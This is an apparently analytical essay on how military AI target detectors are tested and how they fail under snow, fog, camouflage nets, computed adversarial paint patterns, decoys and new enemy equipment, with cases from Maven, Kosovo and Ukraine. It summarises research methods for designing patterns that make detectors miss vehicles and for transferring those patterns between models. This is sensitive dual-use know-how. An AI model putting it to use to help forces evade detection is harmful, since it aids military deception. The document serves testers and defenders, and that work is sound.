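Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China that after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the models could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, only partly because of snow. The US military gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models. Scores then began to recover, but Manson says this took time. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, she describes a scramble to retrain the models overnight.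 The two accounts are compatible if good results took several rounds of retraining.

Terrain caused a similar problem. According to Manson, models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. An enemy can exploit this type of weakness at any time by hiding in a forest, but the forest may not be where the enemy needs to go.

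No newer accuracy figure for Maven in snow seems to be public, though the system has become much more important. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the software platform that grew out of the project has about 80,000 users, but it gives no accuracy figures by weather. The platform helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The 30% figure describes models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

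There is also no sign that Russia timed its movements to exploit Maven. Snow is common in Ukraine in February, and the invasion would probably have met it regardless of what software the Americans had. Maven's trouble with snow looks like ordinary distribution shift, though an enemy could have deliberately exploited it by waiting for snow.

How much an enemy can raise the failure rate by choosing the weather depends partly on the system's average accuracy, because a higher average leaves more room for the rate to rise. If Maven's average accuracy was roughly 60%, its failure rate was 40%, and an enemy who timed a quarter of encounters for snow would have raised it to 47.5%. In the invented example, timing the same share of encounters raises the rate from 2.1% to 11.6%.

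### What limits the enemy

Waiting for bad weather can have serious drawbacks. If the 2% of snow in the example came as whole days, there would be about seven snow days a year, probably all in winter. An army has to feed and arm its soldiers every day, so it cannot limit its supply runs to those seven days. Snow also slows the trucks, and their tracks may be visible from the air.

Suppose a drone is always overhead, it destroys every truck it detects, and every truck it misses gets through. A truck that leaves on a clear day has a 1% chance of arriving, and one that waits for snow has a 40% chance. Waiting for snow is then worthwhile if the harm from the delay is less than 39% of the value of a successful delivery. A load of spare tyres could probably wait, but shells for a battle already under way could not. Waiting for fog raises the chance of arriving only to 5%, so the harm from that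 delay would have to be less than 4% of the delivery's value.

In reality there is often no drone overhead, so a truck on a clear road has a much better chance than 1% and less reason to wait. But it should still be true that the weaker the detector is in some condition, the more the enemy gains by waiting for it. So s should fall if developers improve the detector's performance in snow, just as the frequency of any dependent condition should fall if they improve performance in that condition.

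Armies may also have to time an attack for reasons other than weather, such as striking before the other side brings up reserves or keeping a date agreed with an ally. Even an army that picks a good day to start cannot choose the weather on the days that follow. The German offensive of 1944 needed more than a week, and the Germans were still fighting when the sky cleared.

An enemy may discover that a detector works poorly in bad weather without ever testing it, so ignorance of the weakness offers limited protection. Finding a paint pattern that fools a model would take experiments, but anyone can guess that fog makes things harder to see. Newspapers reported in 2024 that Maven had trouble with snow. Even a commander who knows nothing about AI may notice that more trucks return on snowy days.

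Testers therefore cannot reliably predict s, but they know the limits. If the three failure rates in the example are right and the enemy can choose only among those types of weather, no schedule can raise the overall rate above 40%.

### Choosing not to fire

The drone's owner can also choose the weather in which it attacks. A commander could forbid automatic attacks in snow, for example. Whether this helps depends on what counts as a failure.

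If a failure is a missed truck, as in the example, the rule makes the drones worse in snow, where they will miss every truck instead of 40% of them. If a failure is a strike on the wrong object, the rule prevents every such strike in snow. With the same invented percentages, the failure rate in the remaining weather would be about 1.3% instead of 2.1%. But an enemy that times a quarter of its journeys for snow would get all of those journeys past the drones.

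False detections are a concern in bad weather. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), which tests detectors on aerial images, describes how dense fog blurs objects seen from high up, making detectors more likely to confuse background structures with targets. In a populated area, a commander might reasonably accept missing some enemy trucks to avoid such errors.

A less drastic option is to change the detector's score threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried this with an existing detector, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

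Detection was much harder at night. On a second set of pictures, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects after dark when it used a threshold that the researchers had set on clear days. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the 20% target produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A weapon that attacks without human approval could not use such a setting, and a human analyst would struggle with it too.

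Any rule that depends on the weather also requires the system to have information about the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from camera images alone, but their estimators failed to isolate fog. A human operator or a weather station could supply it instead, although conditions at the station may differ from those over the target. Reporting only whether there is fog may not be enough either, because Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari found that their detector became unreliable within a narrow range of visibility. The rule would then have to specify how thick the fog can get before the drone stops attacking.

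The force could also hand the search over to radar or human operators in bad weather. The detector would then need to work only in the conditions where it does well, and its test results would be easier to rely on. But someone would have to test the radar or the operators in snow, because the enemy would have a reason to look for their weaknesses too.

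## Camouflage, from netting to computed patterns

Snow can change how a vehicle looks, and an army can do so deliberately by tying branches to the bonnet or painting on a computed pattern. These methods work in different ways, which affects how much we can learn about one by testing another.

### How camouflage lowers a detector's score

Ordinary camouflage removes some of the features a detector uses to recognize a vehicle. A net over a howitzer hides the barrel and wheels, so the camera doesn't record them. Paint that matches the background lowers contrast and makes the vehicle's edges fainter. Branches that stick out past the hull break up its outline.

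All of this also makes a vehicle harder for people to see. A computed pattern can leave the whole vehicle in plain view and still lower the model's score, because a computer arranged its shapes to weaken the features the model relies on. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) examined which parts of an aerial image supported the label "vehicle" when a decal lay on top of the vehicle. It found that the decal suppressed the evidence beneath it rather than drawing the model's attention to itself.

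### Nets and branches that the detector had never seen

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, measured the effect of ordinary camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They took a detector trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones from the web. They then retrained it on images of which a quarter had camouflage added by image-editing software. The scores are mAP out of 100.

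| Test photographs | Number | Trained without camouflage | Trained with synthetic camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Multi-spectral covers are meant to work against infrared sensors as well as ordinary cameras. They change a vehicle's surface but leave its shape mostly visible, and the researchers attribute the smaller drop to this. The web photographs were presumably ordinary colour images, so the 75.4 doesn't measure how well the covers hide heat.

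The detector loses points when it mistakes one type of netted howitzer for another, even if its operator only needs to know that a howitzer is there. The fall from 86.6 to 56.8 therefore does not mean that it overlooked 30% more vehicles. Most of the photographs were close-ups from ground level, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. Telling similar types apart was harder, since six of the seven classes shared features such as a turret, a barrel and tracks. The test doesn't cover views from a drone high above, where a net might hide the vehicle altogether.

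Retraining recovered a little under half of the lost points, without using real photographs of camouflaged vehicles or hurting performance on plain ones. A much cruder method, drawing black bars across some of the training images, also raised the score on camouflaged vehicles, from 56.8 to 62.6. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on partly hidden vehicles, whatever is hiding them.

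The version that did best overall fell from 75.4 to 70.9 on multi-spectral covers, although scores varied enough between training runs that some of the drop could be chance. The editing software had not produced convincing images of these covers. After the researchers tuned the software on 14 real examples and raised the share of synthetic images to half, the score on the covers rose to 79.8, but the overall camouflage score dropped to 64.9. Preparing a model for one type of camouflage may therefore make it worse on another, and an enemy who found out could switch to the type it handles poorly.

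These results come from one detector and a small test set, with only four classes of vehicle under multi-spectral covers. Still, it seems reasonable to treat nets and branches as the TNO team did, as a distribution shift like a change in weather. A net covers the same parts of a vehicle whichever model is used, so testers can photograph netted vehicles and measure how often a given detector fails on them.

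### Random and computed patterns in the same colours

Testers can't do the same as easily with computed patterns. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, compared random and computed camouflage. Both kinds consisted of angular patches of colour, like the splinter camouflage that armies already use. For the computed patterns, software could rearrange the patches but had to keep the same colours. The researchers put the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people and ran a person detector.

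In a palette of night colours, the detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for people in random patterns and 0.26 for people in computed ones. In the other four palettes, it was between 0.59 and 0.65 for random patterns and between 0.26 and 0.29 for computed ones. Each comparison used the same colours and style, so nearly all of the difference must come from how the patches were arranged.

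The effect depended on how much of the person the pattern covered. When the researchers pasted flat patches onto ordinary photographs of people, even the patterns designed for clothing lowered AP by only 0.04 to 0.07 compared with random ones. A small panel on the side of a truck might have a similarly weak effect.

The patterns' effect also depended on colour. When the researchers kept the shapes but changed the palette, the computed patterns were only about as effective as random ones. Changing a single colour mattered less, but lightening the dark green in one pattern still raised AP by about 0.17. Paint fades, collects dust and looks different at dusk, so a computed pattern could lose some of its effect in the field. The researchers did not test this, because the whole experiment was digital.

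They describe the computed patterns as indistinguishable from random ones to a human observer. This is plausible given how they made the patterns, but they did not test whether people could tell the two apart.

### How much the search adds on vehicles

The Fraunhofer experiment has no score for people in plain clothes, so it can't show how much damage the random camouflage did by itself. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of camouflage from the effect of targeting a detector. The study used software to repaint vehicles in existing photographs in two stages. The first stage only made each vehicle resemble its surroundings. The second kept that style but also searched for versions that a particular detector would miss.

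The table gives the detector's average precision out of 100, counting a box as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with the true one.

| Photographs | Original vehicle | Blended with surroundings | Blended, with a search against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground level | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
| Aerial | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 |

Blending alone lowered the detector's score by 18 points at ground level and 6 from the air. The search lowered it by another 52 and 74 points, respectively. A tester who measured only ordinary camouflage in the aerial photographs would have concluded that camouflage had little effect on the detector.

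Ordinary camouflage sometimes had a larger effect. Fang and colleagues also gave each vehicle the look of something common in that type of scene, such as grass or a building, which is more practical for a vehicle that moves. On a second detector, this lowered the aerial score from 97.8 to 52.9 without any search.

The low scores in the last column probably overstate what an army could achieve, because the software designed a new appearance for every photograph, whereas a real truck keeps the same paint as it moves. To test how well a single design works in different places, Fang and colleagues pasted a few camouflaged vehicles into new backgrounds of the same general type, some of them rainy, foggy or wintry. The detector scored 38.2 on these, compared with 99.5 on the same vehicles without camouflage, so the designs still worked in new places, though less well.

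The researchers also asked volunteers to compare pictures edited by three methods. Volunteers picked the new method 53% of the time when asked which best matched a vehicle to its immediate surroundings, and 85% of the time when the aim was to match a common object in the scene. In a separate comparison with weaker versions of the same method, they chose the full version as the most natural in 71% of cases for aerial photographs and 95% for ground-level ones. But volunteers only compared edited pictures, and were not asked to find a hidden vehicle or to say which of two camouflaged vehicles a computer had designed to fool a detector.

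### Patterns computed on another model

A pattern that an enemy designs on a stand-in detector often works against others too, at least among research models. The Fraunhofer team computed all its patterns on one version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, and tested them on others in the family. The patterns lowered AP by about 0.37 on average, with drops ranging from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least.

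Patterns also transferred between detectors with quite different designs. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern for an entire car in a driving simulator. It cut average precision from 90.2 to 2.2 out of 100 on the detector they had designed it against, and from 90–98 to 6–28 on five others.

The results from Fang and colleagues show how much of the search's effect carries over to another model. Averaged over both styles of blending, their second detector scored 97.8 on the original aerial photographs and about 69 when the software only blended the vehicles in, without searching. Its score fell to 33.7 when the software searched against the first detector, and to 12.4 when it searched against the second detector itself. An attacker with only a stand-in could therefore get well over half of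 the further drop in score that searching against the real detector produced.

How well a computed pattern evades a detector can depend heavily on the stand-in model used to design it. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, computed clothing patterns in military colours and measured how often the wearer went undetected. Patterns designed on one stand-in evaded YOLOv9 in 56% of cases, while patterns designed by the same method on another evaded it in 14%. An enemy who can't test against the real detector has no easy way to know which result to expect.

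Transfer between detectors in the Fraunhofer and Liang experiments may not predict transfer to military detectors. The detectors in those experiments were all trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and models that share training data may well share weaknesses. A military detector trained on drone footage might have different ones. None of the experiments used a detector from a fielded weapon, so the size of the effect on such detectors is unknown. But it would be unwise to assume in a threat model that an attacker needs access to the system.

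### Physical trials

A physical pattern has to work after it is printed, in changing light and within the limits of the camera. Two recent attempts to fool overhead detectors with printed patterns had very different results.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) placed printed patches on and around real cars. In digital tests, strips on the ground around the car worked best, lowering the detector's score by an average of 85.5%. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better because it stayed visible, reducing the score to between about 20% and 34% of its normal level. A car that normally scored 0.9 would then score at most about 0.31, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would discard the detection.

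The printed patterns were effective, but the one that did best in digital tests did not do best when printed. The attacker also had full access to the detector, an older model, YOLOv3. Adding simulated weather while designing the patterns did not reliably make them more effective.

Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals within the limits of a real printer's colours, a flat panel on a vehicle and the blur of a camera at altitude. In simulation, the decal succeeded 12.1% of the time. They found no sign that the attack carried over to photographs of the printed version, but the test was too small to rule out success rates of up to 13.3%, so the printed decal may have worked as well as the simulated one.

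Their simulated results were weak partly because they compared each decal with a control of the same size. Much of the apparent success against object detectors came simply from having an object on the vehicle. After they subtracted this effect, no detector's failure rate rose by more than 2.6 percentage points. Some of the effect Woo and Lee measured could have the same cause, if a plain sheet on the roof would also have lowered the score.

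Distance is another obstacle. In Shrestha and colleagues' set-up, about seven of the smallest details in a two-metre decal fit across a single pixel of the aerial image, so the camera blends them together. Larger shapes should survive better. Earlier trials don't settle how well patches work in practice. According to the same paper, one team installed patches on and near cars and found that they worked against an overhead detector, while another concluded that the real-world threat may be lower than previous research suggested.

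Three other trials used scale models:

- Liang and colleagues printed their pattern on 1:24 models of a car and found real conditions harder than the simulator. It worked less well from low angles. In the simulator, they attributed the same weakness to the tyres, which the pattern did not cover and which helped the detector recognise the car. (The crews who painted stripes on Russian trucks painted the tyres too.)
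- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates between 66% and 73% on a 1:18 model, depending on the type of detector. This was a decline from the digital results, mainly because the simulated scenes did not closely match the real ones.
- Fang and colleagues projected their camouflage onto 18-centimetre models in near darkness, and the detector failed on all 15 images.

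Even if the 15 trials behind the last result were independent, 15 successes would support only a success rate of at least 82% at 95% confidence. The researchers also used strict thresholds, counting a vehicle in the aerial scenes as detected only if its score exceeded 0.948. A system with a threshold of 0.5 might have detected some of the camouflaged models.

No single correction factor converts a digital result into a physical one. The loss of effect ranged from none in a darkened room to possibly all of it for decals seen from above. A more useful trial, which none of these studies ran, would be to paint full-size trucks in random and computed patterns of the same colours and film them from a drone.

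### Telling computed patterns from ordinary ones

Suppose an army issues two sets of camouflage in the same cloth and colours, one with a random pattern and the other with a computed one. If search makes a condition adversarial, the first set is natural and the second is an attack. An observer, or a tester sorting photographs by eye, might not be able to tell them apart. The operational profile would list both as "splinter camouflage, night colours", so it would not show a switch from one to the other, however much that switch worsened the detector's performance.

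The detector itself could help separate computed patterns from ordinary camouflage. A tester could generate a few hundred random patterns in the enemy's colours, add them digitally to pictures of the same vehicle, and compare their detection scores with the score for the enemy's pattern. If the enemy's pattern lowered the score more than 99% of the random ones did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Recolouring might offer another clue, since the computed patterns in the Fraunhofer experiment lost their effect when the palette changed, whereas a net would still hide the barrel in any colour.

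This method would miss a pattern the enemy computed on a poor stand-in, but such a pattern would do little damage. A bigger problem is that a tester who checks hundreds of enemy paint jobs will find a few that look suspicious by chance. The method could also flag a pattern that spread only because crews copied surviving trucks.

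## Decoys and the share of false targets

Camouflage causes a detector to miss real vehicles, while decoys, such as wooden tanks or mannequins in uniform, cause it to detect false targets.

A detector that reports a decoy as a real target may be working as its developers intended. A person labelling a photograph of a good dummy tank for the training set would probably have written "tank" too. Nobody has edited the image or covered any part of the object, and the picture may not contain enough information to show that the object is a dummy.

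### How to score a hit on a dummy

If a road has ten real vehicles and thirty decoys, a detector that accepts 95% of the vehicles and 60% of the decoys will report 9.5 vehicles and 18 decoys on average. If it makes no other false reports, its score depends on how the testers label the decoys.

| Label for the decoys | Share of "vehicles" found | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|
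| "Not a vehicle", because of what they are | 95% | 35% |
| "Vehicle", because of what they look like | 69% | 100% |

With the first label, every decoy the detector accepts counts as a failure. With the second, the 18 accepted decoys count as successes and the 12 rejected ones as misses, so the detector loses points for rejecting decoys, which its users badly need it to do. A team that labels photographs by eye could adopt the second scoring without meaning to.

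Neither scoring accounts for how much a wasted shot matters. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes flying A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo in 1999. He and other pilots could hardly tell a decoy from a real target at medium altitude, so they often struck whatever they found. If the target disappeared when they hit it, it was probably a decoy. Haun argues that when targets are rare and weapons plentiful, it is better to waste some bombs than to let real targets escape.

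Haun's rule amounts to attacking whenever p × V > c, where p is the share of detections that are real, V is the value of destroying a real target, and c is the cost of a shot. If p is 35%, an attack is worthwhile when destroying a real vehicle is worth more than about 2.9 times the cost of the shot. Hitting a dummy then wastes only the cost of the shot, at least where a stray strike would not endanger civilians. He accepts that decoys could matter more to air forces that depend on a limited number of expensive guided weapons.

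### When only the mix changes

If the enemy puts out k decoys for every real vehicle, the share of detections that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60 × k)

| Decoys per real vehicle | Share of detections that are real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 10 | 14% |

The detector is equally skilled in every row. Testers who used one decoy for every ten vehicles would find that 94% of detections were real, and more trials would only make them more certain of that figure. If the enemy then put out three decoys per vehicle, it would drop to 35%. No test with a fixed mix can estimate the share of decoys that a force will meet in battle, because the enemy chooses it.

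Testers can still measure the 95% and the 60% separately, and commanders can use them to work out the result for the mix they expect. But the 60% applies only to the decoys in the test, and a better decoy would raise it.

Improving the detector forces the enemy to use more decoys for the same effect. If developers cut the share of decoys it misclassifies as real from 60% to 10%, then 76% of detections are real when there are three decoys per vehicle. To bring that back down to 35%, the enemy would need 180 decoys for its ten vehicles instead of 30. It might not be able to build and place that many wooden tanks convincingly, but it could perhaps manage that many mannequins.

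### Kosovo in 1999

During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo hid their armour and put out decoys. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the tanks NATO had supposedly damaged were wooden decoys draped with plastic sheeting. How much real equipment NATO hit has never been fully settled. The table combines figures from *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, and from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000).

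| Who gave the figure | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claim | 13 | 6 | 27 |

Much of the gap between NATO and Newsweek comes from counting different things. Newsweek used a draft by a team that searched for wrecks in July, at least four weeks after the last strikes. The team found 14 destroyed tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, and NATO counted all 26 in its tank category. NATO's other 67 "tanks" left no wreck, but NATO had other evidence for each, such as cockpit video or a witness.

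Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the full breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

- 26 left a wreck that investigators found.
- 67 had support from several sources.
- 19 were duplicate reports.
- 60 were impossible to confirm.
- 9 were strikes on decoys.

Without the duplicates, 162 reports remain, and the nine known decoys make up about 6% of them. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because many of the 60 may have hit real tanks or missed them, and some of the 67 could have hit dummies too. According to *Disjointed War*, a "successful strike" meant that an aircraft had delivered its weapon on "what appeared to be a valid target", as confirmed by at least two sources. A dummy that looked real to the pilot and in the cockpit video could meet NATO's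 standard.

NATO argued that Yugoslav crews had removed most of the damaged vehicles and, according to Castle, that tracks showed where tanks had been dragged away. Haun later visited six of his strike sites, and witnesses at one told him that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed vehicles away. *Disjointed War* is more sceptical. It says that the team searching for wrecks found no drag marks, that Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters, and that departing units looked largely undamaged. Yugoslavia's own arms-control declarations show only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999, although it had an obvious reason to understate its losses. *Disjointed War* concludes that the damage was relatively modest, which seems right, but nobody can say how much of the shortfall was due to decoys and how much to misses, repairs or repeated reports.

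### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that carry a warhead and crash into their targets. It has flown cheaper decoys alongside the Shaheds since at least late July 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The two main types of decoy are the Gerbera and the Parodiya, which Russia builds from materials such as foam and plywood.

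Estimates of the decoy share range from 30% to about 40%. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones, leaving about 40% decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives 38% for the same launches. A Ukrainian air force spokesman put the share at about 40% in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports an independent analyst's May 2026 estimate of 30–40%.

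This agreement may not be independent confirmation, because the German foundation took its figures from Ukrainian air force reports and Anokhin's identical total suggests that he did too. The air force also has to classify some drones that it sees only on radar. In 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that only a third of launches were real Shaheds, but called this number "extremely uncertain".

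Even a correct decoy share for December would be a poor guide to the next month, since Russia decides how many of each type to launch. The share also affects how to interpret Ukraine's interception rates. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine reported stopping about 83% of more than 1,900 drones, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. The rate was 77.4% for jet-powered Shaheds and 91% for a group that combined propeller-driven Shaheds with decoys. If half of that group were decoys, the interception rate for its armed Shaheds could be anywhere from 82% to 100%, depending on how many of the drones that got through were armed.

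Stopping a decoy can be a success or a failure, depending on the weapon. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts the price of a Russian decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western interceptor missile between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Shooting one at the other is a bad trade unless the drone might have been armed. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so a Sting that destroys a $10,000 decoy leaves Ukraine ahead. (Maurin's company makes decoys, which gives him a reason to stress their value.)

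### Mannequins and dummy launchers

The drone decoys deceive both radar and the people who must decide what to shoot. Russia also fits mock-up air-to-air missiles to some Shaheds to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and attract interceptor units, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. The bluff is plausible because at least one Shahed carried a real missile in late 2025.

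In early November 2026, reports described a decoy said to be meant to fool AI. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks parked beside roads in occupied Ukraine, with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN says the decoys are "likely" meant to fool drones with machine vision, such as the Hornet-2, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work.

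The evidence for this purpose is thin. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* traces the explanation to the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published a 12-second video and suspected the posts were there to fool AI. Neither report cites a Russian order or statement to support it. The timing fits, since Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on those roads in May, but the dummies could equally be meant to draw human-guided drones away from real gun teams.

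Russian forces also used mannequins well before anyone offered the AI explanation. In October 2024, UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relayed a Telegraph report on uniformed mannequins lined up in a wood. They were probably meant to attract FPV drones, which pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. A source in a Ukrainian special unit said Russia had increased its use of fake soldiers around Kherson since 2022. Ukraine had also put out mannequins in the Kharkiv region.

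A mannequin, unlike zebra stripes, can fool people as well as software, so its design is weak evidence of which the Russians meant to fool. It may have to fool both, because a human approves every strike, according to a statement by Ukraine's Brave1 initiative reported in Berliner Zeitung.

A case from December involved only human observers. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog launcher at a Russian position. The brigade's spokesman said that Russian forces leave such dummies in view near real weapons, which they hide much better. When Ukrainian drone operators look for the source of Russian artillery fire, they may find the dummy first. In another case, the Russians made a wrecked tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a shelter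 nearby.

Using decoys this way can also cause more missed targets, even if the detector would have recognised the real tank. Operators who think they have found it may stop looking, and a one-way drone that dives on the wreck cannot keep searching.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how decoys affect automated systems in battle. Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk, saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a decoy to work best the first time it is used against a system, because developers can then train the system to recognise it.

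### What gives a decoy away

A decoy has to imitate only what the other side can check, so each additional check gives the decoy's makers something else to imitate. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, describes drone operators comparing readings from several sensors, studying how an object behaves and consulting databases of known equipment. It judged that full automation of this work "remains out of reach".

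A recently driven truck has a warm engine, while a wooden decoy is about as warm as the ground around it. The enemy can install a heater in the decoy, but the heater needs fuel or power and someone to maintain it. According to UNIAN, some decoys already imitate heat and radar signals.

Foam and plywood reflect little radar energy. Maurin explains that the Gerbera and Parodiya carry a Luneburg lens, which sends radar waves back towards their source and makes a small drone look like a Shahed. The lens must be fairly cheap, since the whole decoy costs less than $10,000.

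A dummy that never moves will eventually look suspicious. The Snake Island Institute says that newer decoys can move, which on land requires wheels and something to pull or drive them. In the air, speed may be harder to copy. Russia's jet-powered drones can reach 600 kilometres per hour, so a drone flying that fast is probably not a propeller-driven foam decoy. Speed would be less useful for telling them apart if Russia built jet-powered decoys.

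**Context.** Tracks, nearby soldiers and recent gunfire all suggest that a vehicle is real. Staging them takes work and may put soldiers at risk, although the 42nd Brigade's opponents did not have to stage the gunfire because a real weapon was firing nearby. Context can also mislead without any decoy. Haun once bombed a barn because muddy tank tracks led to it from military earthworks and intelligence had placed tanks in the village. Serbian tanks had used the barn but left the day before, and the family who owned it had moved in their tractor, car and 60 sheep.

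A second sensor can help a great deal until the enemy responds. Suppose the force adds a thermal camera that accepts 95% of real vehicles and 20% of unheated decoys, and attacks only when both cameras agree. If their errors are independent, the system accepts about 90% of vehicles and 12% of decoys. With three decoys per vehicle, 71% of detections are real instead of 35%. If the enemy then buys thirty heaters, one for each decoy, and the thermal camera accepts 95% of the heated decoys, the share of real detections falls back to 35%. The force is then slightly worse off than it was with one camera, because it misses about 10% of real vehicles instead of 5%.

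### The perfect decoy

A perfect decoy here is one that gives every sensor on the drone the same readings as a real vehicle. No detector, however well trained, can accept real vehicles at a higher rate than perfect decoys. With k decoys per real vehicle, the share of detections that are real is 1 / (1 + k). That share is 25% with three decoys per vehicle, and it approaches zero as the enemy adds more.

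This makes a worst-case claim uninformative when it sets no limit on decoys. If the threat model allows any decoy in any number, an excellent detector and a terrible one have the same worst case, in which nearly everything they attack is fake unless they attack nothing. A buyer cannot use such a claim to choose between detectors, a problem familiar from missile defence.

Testers can make the claim useful again by limiting the decoys they assume the attacker will use. They might allow at most three decoys per vehicle, each costing less than $10,000 and having no heat source. If the detector accepts at least 95% of real vehicles and no permitted decoy fools it more than 60% of the time, at least about 35% of its detections will be real. Someone then has to justify those limits with evidence about the enemy's manufacturing capacity and budget, and revise them when the enemy starts putting heaters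 in its decoys.

A decoy can also be turned into a weapon. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* cites Ukrainian military intelligence on the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead. Another Kyiv Independent article says that a growing share of Russia's foam-and-plywood decoys carry small warheads, which makes it impossible to tell decoys from threats in real time. An air-defence crew that cannot tell them apart has good reason to shoot at both if it has enough interceptors.

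## New enemy equipment and tactics

Long before a war begins, testers can photograph a truck under a net or build a plywood tank, but they can't photograph a vehicle the enemy hasn't built or film a tactic nobody has tried. How long a test result stays valid once the enemy introduces new equipment or tactics depends partly on why the enemy made the change.

| Why the enemy made the change | Example | If the detector learns to recognise it |
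|---|---|---|
| For reasons unrelated to drones | A new truck that costs less to run | The enemy keeps the truck |
| To survive weapons in general | A steel shed over a tank | The enemy keeps the shed while it stops explosives |
| To exploit a weakness in this detector | Stripes, if they fool drones and do nothing else | The enemy drops the stripes and tries something else |

An object detector usually assigns labels from a fixed list. Given an unfamiliar type of vehicle, it either applies the closest label or scores the vehicle too low to report. A wrong label may be harmless, because an operator who reads "KamAZ" over a newer truck still knows that a truck is there.

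To test how a model might handle new equipment that an enemy buys for reasons unrelated to the model, testers can remove one type of vehicle from the training set, retrain the model, and count how often it still finds that type. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses a related method, testing eight off-the-shelf detectors on military images that only the partners in a European defence project can see, so no public model can have learned from them. The detectors may still have been trained on other pictures of the same vehicles, since photographs of many army vehicles are easy to find online.

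### Sheds on tanks

In April 2024, a Russian tank appeared in Ukraine under a crude steel structure that hid almost all of it. TWZ's *Bizarre Turtle Tank Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely* describes the structure as an extreme version of the anti-drone cages that crews had already been fitting. Russian soldiers call these vehicles "assault garages" or "sheds".

Crews seem to have built turtle tanks to get through minefields under drone attack. According to The Armourer's Bench's *Turtle Tank*, some also carry jammers, mine rollers or ploughs, and some deliver troops. TWZ's *New Russian Turtle Tank Emerges On The Battlefield Features Electronic Warfare System* points out that the shell severely limits how far the turret can turn and how much the crew can see. Crews seem unlikely to accept those limits just to confuse software.

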